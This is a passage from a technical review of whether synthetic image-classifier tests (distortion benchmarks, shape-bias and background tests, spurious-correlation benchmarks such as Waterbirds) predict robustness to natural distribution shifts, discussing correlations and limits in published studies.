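No single distortion predicts robustness to every natural shift. Brightness is the best predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, noise predicts well only for video, and no distortion correlates above 0.16 with ImageNet-A. The best correlations are also somewhat inflated by chance, because they are the highest of more than 40.

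Stylized images are the closest thing in the table to a shortcut test, since a model that relies on texture should do badly on them. Their correlations of 0.32 with ImageNetV2 and 0.24 with ObjectNet correspond to about 10% and 6% of the variation. These correlations are higher than the average distortion's but not higher than those of brightness, which has no obvious connection with shortcuts.

The two brightness rows show how much these correlations can depend on how the image files were prepared. Taori and colleagues tested both the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, and their own versions computed in memory. Brightness's correlation with ObjectNet was 0.48 with one version and 0.11 with the other. This makes it hard to interpret such a score as a measure of one underlying ability.

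### Why training on a good predictor may not help

Training on brightened and darkened images may do little for robustness on new photographs, even if robustness to brightness changes goes with it. A model trained this way and tested by Taori and colleagues had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.36 for the same network trained normally. A model trained on changes in colour saturation scored −0.27. Both models also had about a point less ordinary accuracy than the normally trained network.

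A simple model shows how this can happen. Let b be robustness to brightness changes and n robustness to a natural shift:

$$b=q+s,\qquad n=q+t$$

Here q is whatever helps with both brightness changes and the natural shift, s helps only with brightness changes, and t helps only with the natural shift. If q, s and t are independent and have equal variance across models, the correlation between b and n is 0.5, close to the 0.56 in the table. Training on brightened images raises only s, so b increases and n does not change.

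Taori and colleagues did not identify the shared factor, but extra training data is a plausible candidate. The networks trained on Instagram pictures were above the line on ImageNetV2, and a collection that large presumably includes photographs taken in many kinds of light.

A synthetic score may help someone choose among models that nobody trained for the test. Once developers train for the test, high scores increasingly come from s, and the correlation that justified using the test weakens.

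In another example, from video, Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness across video frames and accuracy on colour distortions, but Taori and colleagues later found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They attributed the difference partly to cleaner video data and partly to the earlier analysis not fully removing the effect of ordinary accuracy. Their network trained on images with altered saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when they changed the saturation, while a normal network lost 12. Between video frames, the same two networks lost 18 and 19 points.

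### Where robustness does carry over

The highest correlation in the table, 0.84, is between adversarial attacks and the worst neighbouring video frame. Both shifts make small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust, much as they did on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. There too they were less accurate on the worst frames than normal networks, though the average gap among ResNet-50 versions was only 0.7 points.

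Training on distorted images sometimes improved accuracy under a natural shift. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 percentage points more accurate than a normally trained one, and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images was 4.0 points more accurate. The gains did not extend consistently to the other natural shifts, and Taori and colleagues could not explain them.

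The best-known exception comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced both ImageNet-R and DeepAugment. DeepAugment makes a warped but recognizable copy of each training picture by passing it through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images, while randomly disturbing the network's weights and internal signals. AugMix, an earlier method, chains simple operations such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours.

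The next table shows ResNet-50 results from the two studies. The distortion and ImageNetV2 figures come from Taori and colleagues, and the ImageNet-R figures come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training | Average accuracy on distortions | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41.6% | 36.1% | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 50.8% | 41.1% | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 53.9% | 42.2% | +0.73 |
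| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.3% | 46.8% | −0.08 |

The distortion score ranks the four networks correctly for ImageNet-R but incorrectly for ImageNetV2. Better ordinary accuracy does not explain the gain on ImageNet-R, because the error rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as clear evidence against the view that such methods cannot help under natural shift.

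Taori and colleagues confirmed the exception when they added ImageNet-R to their study. A larger network trained with both methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R but showed no benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between robustness to distortions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

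Hendrycks and colleagues explain the pattern by what the natural shift changes. Paintings and embroidery differ from photographs in texture and other local detail, which these augmentations also disturb. Blur fits the same explanation, since they found that performance on artificial blur tracked performance on 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs. But when they trained classifiers on North American storefronts and tested them on French ones, error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. Distorting an image does not imitate the differences in architecture and design between French and North American shops.

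### Choosing distortions that predict better

Some of ImageNet-C's distortions, such as several kinds of noise, test much the same ability, so that ability counts several times in the average. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better-balanced selection of distortions would predict natural robustness more closely.

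They measured how much training a network on each of 40 distortions protected it against the others, and used the results to sort the distortions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and spatial transformations. To check the categories, they tested 21 models on every distortion. The correlation between robustness to two distortions averaged 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.

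Laugros and colleagues then assembled thousands of random benchmarks and compared each with five natural test sets. The correlation rose when benchmarks included more distortions, covered more categories of distortion, or used equal numbers from each category. Benchmarks with three distortions from every category had an average correlation of 0.748, against 0.702 for ImageNet-C. The correlation improved most on ImageNet-R, from 0.565 to 0.707, but fell on ImageNetV2, from 0.857 to 0.785, which they could not explain.

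These correlations look far stronger than 0.24, but they aren't comparable with it, because Laugros and colleagues defined robustness as the raw drop in accuracy, which depends on how accurate a model is to start with. On the invented line from the previous section, where logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6, a model with 70% ordinary accuracy drops 14 points and one with 84% drops 10, although neither has any effective robustness. More accurate models therefore tend to have smaller drops on both kinds of test, which makes the drops correlate.

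Differences in ordinary accuracy could account for much of the correlation. Laugros and colleagues wrote that their models had comparable ordinary accuracies, but the models ranged from ResNet-18 to a large network trained on Instagram pictures, and Taori and colleagues list those two at 69.8% and 84.2%.

The advantage over ImageNet-C is also uncertain. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The comparison is more precise than that interval implies because the same models were tested on both benchmarks, but the difference of 0.046 is still small. The consistent trends across thousands of benchmarks are stronger evidence for balance.

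### Rechecks in 2025 and 2026

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a different task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs mostly from German cities in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on artificially distorted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average performance across the distortions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on ACDC, and the researchers concluded that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy for real ones.

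The results for individual conditions are less reassuring:

| Synthetic distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, so a distortion named after a weather condition is not necessarily the best test of performance in that condition. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance across models dating from 2015 to 2023. Newer models are probably better at labelling streets in any weather, which alone would produce a positive correlation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation, but it draws on the same benchmarking work and so adds little independent support.

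Evidence about training methods is somewhat more favourable. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods across eight datasets, training more than 100,000 models. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, and simple image augmentations did best overall on both synthetic and real-world datasets. These findings fit the DeepAugment result better than they fit the failures on ImageNetV2. But this broad tendency does not show that a particular distortion score would have picked the best method for a particular natural shift.

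Li and colleagues built *LAION-C* from six distortions that are unlikely to appear in web training data, because the older distortions may already appear there. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small stickers cut from other images. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank agreement between ImageNet-C and LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means the benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order and the rest in opposite orders. Because the two rankings differ, at most one of them can match the ranking under a given natural shift.

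The new distortions also separate models better. For nine models trained on web images, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 points on other common OOD test sets, though this wider spread doesn't establish that LAION-C predicts natural robustness.

The older distortions still reduce accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families, all trained on well over 100 million images. A distortion that imitates the view through frosted glass cut the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

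Models can even score well on distortion tests by using shortcuts. LAION-C includes images covered with stickers, which hide about 92% of the object at the highest setting. Across all settings, the best model identified an average of 53.4% of these images, compared with 35.7% for the best human observer. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the bits of background still visible between the stickers.

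## Do tests of texture, shape and background reliance predict natural robustness?

A network's preference for shape over texture helps predict its accuracy on paintings and sketches. It adds little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts for newly collected photographs. A literature search found no study that compares synthetic scores for background reliance with accuracy on the ImageNet variants.

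### The claim that shape makes networks robust

Geirhos and colleagues argued that ImageNet networks recognize objects mainly by texture, and that networks relying on shape are more robust. They reasoned that noise, rain and snow disturb fine surface detail but leave an object's shape mostly intact.

The 1,280 cue-conflict images combine 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 texture images, such as patches of animal skin, from 16 everyday categories. Style transfer adjusts an image's pixels until, as measured by a trained network's responses, its layout matches the object photograph and its surface statistics match the texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue, so a network with 150 shape answers and 450 texture answers scores 0.25. The score excludes answers that match neither cue. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially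 robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran six networks on 1,200 of the images, and between 27% and 44% of each network's answers matched neither.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81. The retrained network was more accurate than the normal one under almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, though it did worse on blurred images. These robustness tests all used artificial distortions.

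They also reported higher ordinary accuracy, but shape bias does not explain that gain well. The gain came from a network trained on stylized and ordinary images together, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. It reached 76.7% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the normal network. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a shape bias of 0.23 for the fine-tuned network and 0.22 for the normal one, so fine-tuning had removed the preference for shape while the accuracy gain remained.

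Other ways of raising shape bias did not reliably improve robustness, even to distortions. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that pretraining on edge maps (line drawings computed from photographs) increased shape bias but did not consistently improve performance on distorted images. Chen and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks classified images by shape about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for normal networks, but were less accurate on ImageNet-C in two of three architectures. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style and less robust to noise.

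### One architecture, 48 ways of training

Because networks with different architectures differ in much besides shape bias, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 networks that all used the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in training. None was trained on images from outside ImageNet. The training methods included image augmentation, adversarial training, training on stylized images, contrastive learning and newer, more carefully tuned versions of ordinary training.

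They averaged accuracy within four groups of tests:

- The in-distribution group held the standard ImageNet test set, a relabelled version of it, and ImageNetV2.
- The robustness group held ImageNet-C, a second set of artificial distortions called ImageNet-C̄, and ImageNet-A.
- The concepts group held ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet.
- The fourth group was a weak adversarial attack on the ImageNet test images.

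They then computed Spearman correlations between shape bias and each group's average. To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled one set of scores and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger correlation (a permutation test). They ignored correlations that chance would produce at least 5% of the time.

Shape bias correlated strongly and negatively with in-distribution accuracy, so the networks most like people on this measure tended to be the least accurate. In networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated with only one of the other three benchmark groups, concepts, and that correlation was moderate and positive. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, and concluded that no single bias they measured could explain how well a network generalizes.

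Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a better guide, with an average correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks, excluding the adversarial attack and Stylized-ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-C̄ had a slightly higher average correlation, at 0.83. Although Stylized-ImageNet is the benchmark designed to remove texture as a cue, it did not track most of the others.

### What raw accuracy hides

These correlations use raw accuracy, not effective robustness. If a training method raises shape bias and lowers ordinary accuracy, the loss can hide a real gain in robustness. Four of the networks show how much this matters:

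| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet (16 broad classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.21 | 76.2% | 63.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% |
| Stylized pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 48.6% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 63.7% | 46.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% |
| Newer ordinary training (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 80.3% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 28.4% | 38.4% |

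The network trained only on stylized pictures is 16 points worse than the normal network on ImageNet but 4 points better on ImageNet-R and 6 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. It therefore does much better on drawings and paintings than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNetV2 it trails by 14.5 points, nearly as much as on ImageNet. The network trained with the newer recipe also beats the normal network on ImageNet-R, but it does so with slightly less shape bias, because it is more accurate in general. When a pool includes both kinds of network, their effects on the raw correlation between shape bias and ImageNet-R accuracy partly cancel.

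The concepts group has a different problem, because it includes Stylized-ImageNet. The network trained on stylized pictures beats the normally trained one by about 21 points on the group average, and 84% of that advantage comes from Stylized-ImageNet. Some of the correlation between shape bias and "concepts" therefore reflects agreement between two synthetic tests built with the same kind of image editing.

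Gavrikov and Keuper found that only strongly texture-biased networks made real gains on ImageNet-A, and suggested that texture may help with those photographs. Ordinary accuracy explains the pattern equally well. The nine networks that scored above 7% on ImageNet-A all had ImageNet accuracies above 79%, and no network below 79% scored higher than 6.4%. This matches the bend in the ImageNet-A line near ResNet-50's accuracy, which Miller and colleagues also allowed for in their fit. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored 10 points below the best one.

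Among the adversarially trained networks that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the attacks used in training, but ImageNet-R accuracy rose and then fell, a pattern that a rank correlation cannot describe. In one series, ImageNet-R accuracy was 39.4% at a shape bias of 0.37, 41.0% at 0.45 and 34.8% at 0.72. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 73.7% to 54.5% over the same range, so the later decline in ImageNet-R accuracy may have little to do with shape. Adversarially trained networks make up about a third of the pool and include most of its strongly shape-biased members, so they strongly influence any overall correlation.

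### Is the measure at fault?

Shape bias might predict poorly because cue-conflict images measure it badly. Kim and colleagues make this case with three objections.

Style transfer does not control how visible the shape and texture are in each picture, and sometimes one of them disappears. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both, people identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. If a network ignores a texture that is unrecognizable, that isn't evidence that it prefers shape.

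Their second objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many shapes or textures a network recognizes. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Shape bias can even rise as a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of networks, ImageNet accuracy fell and shape bias rose.

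The third is that the test counts only a few of the 1,000 possible answers. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a scoring rule that allows only "cat" and "dog" records the answer as "cat".

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. For ten classes with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, it shows white contours on a black background. For ten classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, it shows rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A network's score is its sensitivity to each cue:

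$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of answers for image i. An image scores 1 if the correct class is ranked first, 0.5 if it is second, and 0.01 if it is hundredth. With this measure, a network can score higher on one cue without scoring lower on the other.

Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. This helps explain a conflict in earlier results from cue-conflict images, where more accurate networks look more texture-biased when only the training varies but more shape-biased when only the architecture varies. The REFINED-BIAS preference score favours shape in both comparisons.

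The evidence that the new measure is correct is weaker than the evidence against the old one. Kim and colleagues judged the new measure partly by whether it gave the results they expected, including that adversarial training should change neither preference. But results from Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network depend more on shape. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognized 22% of objects from their silhouettes, compared with 4% for a normal one, on images that both had originally classified correctly. When Chen and colleagues cut images into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shape, its accuracy was 34%, compared with 58% for the normal network. The adversarially trained network's filters also smooth out fine detail, which may put it at a disadvantage on thin white contours.

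REFINED-BIAS also measures what a network can recognize from one cue alone, not what it relies on when both cues are present. All of Kim and colleagues' performance comparisons use ordinary ImageNet accuracy, not accuracy under natural shift.

The two studies tested many of the same networks, however, so their published figures can be combined. For the 20 networks in Kim and colleagues' set that had no adversarial training, the rank correlations are:

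| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, with ImageNet accuracy held constant | ImageNetV2, with ImageNet accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias from cue-conflict images | −0.50 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Shape sensitivity from REFINED-BIAS | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Shape sensitivity appears to predict performance on ImageNet-R better than the older measure only when ordinary accuracy is not held constant. When it is, the older measure does at least as well. With 20 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.3 to 0.85, and the interval for the correlation of 0.48 starts just above zero, so the data don't show whether the two correlations differ. For ImageNetV2, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

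This is better evidence than the raw correlations that shape bias predicts robustness, but only for renditions. It doesn't show that shape bias causes the robustness, because several of the 20 networks were trained on images with disturbed textures, which could raise shape bias and separately improve accuracy on paintings.

Shape bias can also change after it has been measured. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs, kept several pretrained networks fixed, and trained only a final classifier on top. The classifiers later chose the texture on 5% of conflicting images if it had matched the label no more often than chance in training, and on 86% if it had always matched. The underlying networks were identical, so a shape score measured on a published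 ImageNet model may not describe that model after a developer adapts it to a new task.

### When texture is the right answer

Shape bias is useful as a warning only if texture is misleading, but many applications depend on texture. For example, a pathologist examining tissue looks at fine, repeated patterns across the whole slide, and there is no single object whose outline could help.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied texture-driven tasks, including tissue slides, fabrics, ground surfaces and the detection of AI-generated images. They split each image into frequency components, from low frequencies, which carry gradual changes such as shading, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though the finer detail was more informative.

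Şirin and colleagues tested whether this was a shortcut by removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on in-distribution test images and by up to 40% on test images with artificial fog. Fog mostly alters low frequencies, so removing them also removes much of the fog. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates how much the networks' learning improved. Results were mixed for blur, which destroys fine detail.

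Another experiment used real photographs of everyday things such as rabbits and flowers, with training on four kinds of surroundings and testing on a fifth. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one comparison and 4% in another. This is some evidence that coarse background cues cause errors under natural shift.

These results make it risky to treat a high shape bias as a general sign of robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper found a correlation of 0.66 between a network's shape bias and its performance on images with only low frequencies. On tissue slides, a network that scores high on both might be relying on the wrong information.

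### Background reliance

Swapping an image's background leaves the object whole, so a test that does this doesn't have to settle whether shape or texture is the proper cue. Xiao and colleagues built their test, ImageNet-9, by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Its score, the background gap, is the accuracy a model loses when the object appears on a background from a random class instead of one from its own class.

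The five networks tested were trained on ImageNet. The last column shows accuracy when a strip of background covers the object. Random guessing would give 11%.

| Network | ImageNet | Background from same class | Background from random class | Background gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3s | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points | 11.9% |
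| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Fourth network | 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points | 20.7% |
| Fifth network | 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points | 20.6% |

More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues concluded that progress on ImageNet had made networks better at using backgrounds and less easily misled by them. Both are possible because a network can extract more information from the background and still give more weight to the object.

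The background gap and natural robustness both follow ordinary accuracy, which could be enough to make the gap look like a good predictor of natural robustness. But models with similar accuracy can have different gaps. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ by less than half a point on ImageNet, yet EfficientNet-b0's gap is twice as large. If background reliance matters under natural shift, pairs like this should differ in effective robustness on photographs with unusual backgrounds.

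We found no study that tests whether scores on these benchmarks predict natural robustness across a pool of models, although nothing technical prevents one. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) evaluated one family of training methods on ImageNet-9, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Researchers have since used ImageNet-9 mainly to rank such methods rather than to test whether its scores predict a model's robustness.

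Adversarial training makes networks look less dependent on texture in the shape test but more dependent on scenery in the background test. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with two normally trained ones and found a larger background gap in the adversarially trained networks. A single synthetic score cannot measure shortcut reliance in general if two of the best-known scores move in opposite directions.

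ObjectNet's photographers placed objects against random backgrounds but also varied rotation and viewpoint, so it does not test background reliance alone, and those other changes may matter more. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) rendered 3D models of objects from ImageNet classes while varying the camera, the lighting and the background's colour independently. Across 20 ImageNet networks, camera distance and elevation caused the most recognition failures, regardless of how accurate the network was on ImageNet. This suggests that unfamiliar viewpoints could account for much of the accuracy lost on ObjectNet, which would make an effect of background reliance hard to detect there. However, they changed only the background's hue and saturation, so they did not show that misleading scenery is harmless.

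## Do methods that win on planted-correlation benchmarks win elsewhere?

Several mitigation methods raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by more than 15 points but seldom bring comparable gains on other kinds of data. The gains from pretraining on more images and from augmenting the training images transfer better, although neither method targets a particular shortcut.

### Benchmarks that disagree

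Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran 20 training methods, including ERM, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used the published worst-group accuracies to check whether different datasets favour the same methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++.

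The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up only about 1% of the training images, so gender is a spurious cue. NICO++ has 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Both datasets use unedited photographs, so both comparisons test whether success against a planted cue carries over to images without one.

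Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network with ERM, replace its final layer, and train the new layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

These are some of the worst-group accuracies from *Change is Hard*:

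| Method | What it does | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimizes average error | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| DFR | Retrains the final layer on balanced groups | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| LISA | Blends pairs of images to weaken the link between cue and label | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| ReWeight | Gives rare groups more weight | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| MMD | Makes the network's internal features similar across groups | 83.9% | 24.4% |
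| Group DRO | Minimizes the error of the worst group | 78.6% | 89.0% |

Much of the weak agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is due to MMD, which ranks fifth on Waterbirds but scores 38 points below ERM on CelebA. Across the 19 methods with published scores on both datasets, the Pearson correlation is 0.38, but it rises to 0.70 without MMD. The rank correlation with all 19 is 0.59, and DFR comes first on both datasets. Waterbirds is therefore a fair guide to CelebA, although a method that does well on Waterbirds can still do badly on CelebA.

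Which method wins also depends on the metric. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. DFR raises precision on the worst class from 60.7% to 77.5% on Waterbirds but lowers it from 76.4% to 63.2% on CelebA. A developer who cares about false alarms might therefore prefer ERM on CelebA, despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

The reversal on NICO++ may not be reliable. The dataset has 60 classes and six contexts, which make 360 possible groups, and its 17,483 test images average about 49 per group. Many published scores are simple fractions such as 25%, 33.3% and 40%, which suggests that the worst group often contains only a few images, so one more correct answer could change a method's rank.

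Other results in the same study support this suspicion. ERM does not use group labels in training, yet with the same pretrained ResNet it scored 25.0% on NICO++ in the experiments with known group labels and 40.0% in those without. When Yang and colleagues withheld group labels from all the methods, DFR had the highest score on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). It beat ERM by 3 points on NICO++, but each score had an uncertainty of about 4 points.

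### What a benchmark needs in order to rank methods

Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark, then ran 22 methods to see which benchmarks meet them.

ERM failure requires ordinary training (ERM) to do clearly worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no shortcut problem to fix. They measured it by the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups. Discriminative power requires different methods to get different scores, which they measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Convergent validity means that a benchmark should agree most with those that test the most similar thing.

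One way to judge how similar two datasets are is to compare how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of each task. A common measure of this is mutual information, which captures how much the cue reveals about the label but not how easily a network can learn the cue. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise while keeping the group labels would leave the mutual information unchanged, even though the network could no longer use the background.

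Their alternative, K, compares two trained models on the worst group of test images:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{ERM})}$$

Here X and Y are the images and correct labels of the worst group (WG), M_ERM is a model trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same model trained with more weight on small groups. Each training image's weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land gets 4,795/3,498, or about 1.4.

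If the ERM model assigns a probability of 0.2 to an image's correct label and the reweighted model assigns 0.6, that image's log ratio is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A high K means penalizing use of the cue helps a lot on the worst group. A K near zero means the penalty makes little difference, and a negative K means it hurts.

Bell and colleagues checked that K behaves as intended. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same K as the original. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by group DRO gave almost the same values (r = 0.97).

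| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | DFR | 87.78% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | CBLoss | 75.08% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | LISA | 86.98% |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | ReWeight | 90.50% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | LISA | 71.09% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | ReSample | 80.00% |
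| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | CRT | 78.22% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | Focal | 37.78% |

CBLoss and ReSample also give rare groups more influence. Focal puts more weight on images that the network classifies poorly, and CRT retrains the final layer on balanced data.

ImageNetBG, a version of the ImageNet-9 background test, meets none of the three requirements. It has no background labels in these experiments, so methods designed to balance backgrounds could only balance the nine classes. Its failure to meet the requirements therefore doesn't show that backgrounds are harmless to ImageNet models.

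To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of benchmarks against the difference in their K values. Waterbirds did well on this test. Its correlation with other benchmarks fell by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K, while ImageNetBG's fell by only 0.03. However, the slopes come from only a few benchmarks, and two of those are Waterbirds and its near-copy, which have the same K and would be expected to agree.

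Some of the pattern may also result from how K is defined, because K measures the benefit of one mitigation method, reweighting. Many of the 22 methods also work by giving rare groups more influence, so their rankings will tend to be similar on two datasets where reweighting helps by similar amounts.

There are no fixed thresholds for passing. ImageNetBG failed on discriminative power with a standard deviation across methods of 2.16 points, while a comparison of animals with plants passed with 2.96.

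### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that developers compute K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best there. They compared this rule with choosing the method that has the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (ReSample).

| Dataset to be solved | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
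|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight datasets. But most of the wins were small, and on MetaShift this approach scored 7.7 points lower than ReSample. On average, it did slightly worse than using ReSample on every dataset.

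To apply the rule, developers also need group labels and must train a reweighted model to compute K. Reweighting is itself a mitigation method, so they have already tried one. With the same labels, they could skip the benchmarks and compare several methods on their own held-out images.

Dollar Street is the most informative case because its failures were not planted. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and earlier studies had found that vision models do worse on pictures from non-Western regions. Choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark, NICO++, gave 59.25% on the worst region, against 58.65% for the method that did best over all benchmarks. Such a small gain could easily be chance, especially given how noisy NICO++ is.

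Dollar Street also has a low K, so a correlation between region and object is probably not the main cause of these failures. A simpler explanation is that the same kind of object looks different in different places, and the training data includes too few examples from some of them. Bell and colleagues ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are useful for this problem at all. Their result doesn't rule out shortcuts, because K detects only the cue that defines the groups, and a network could still rely on something else in the room that nobody labelled.

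### Methods that win on planted cues and lose on natural data

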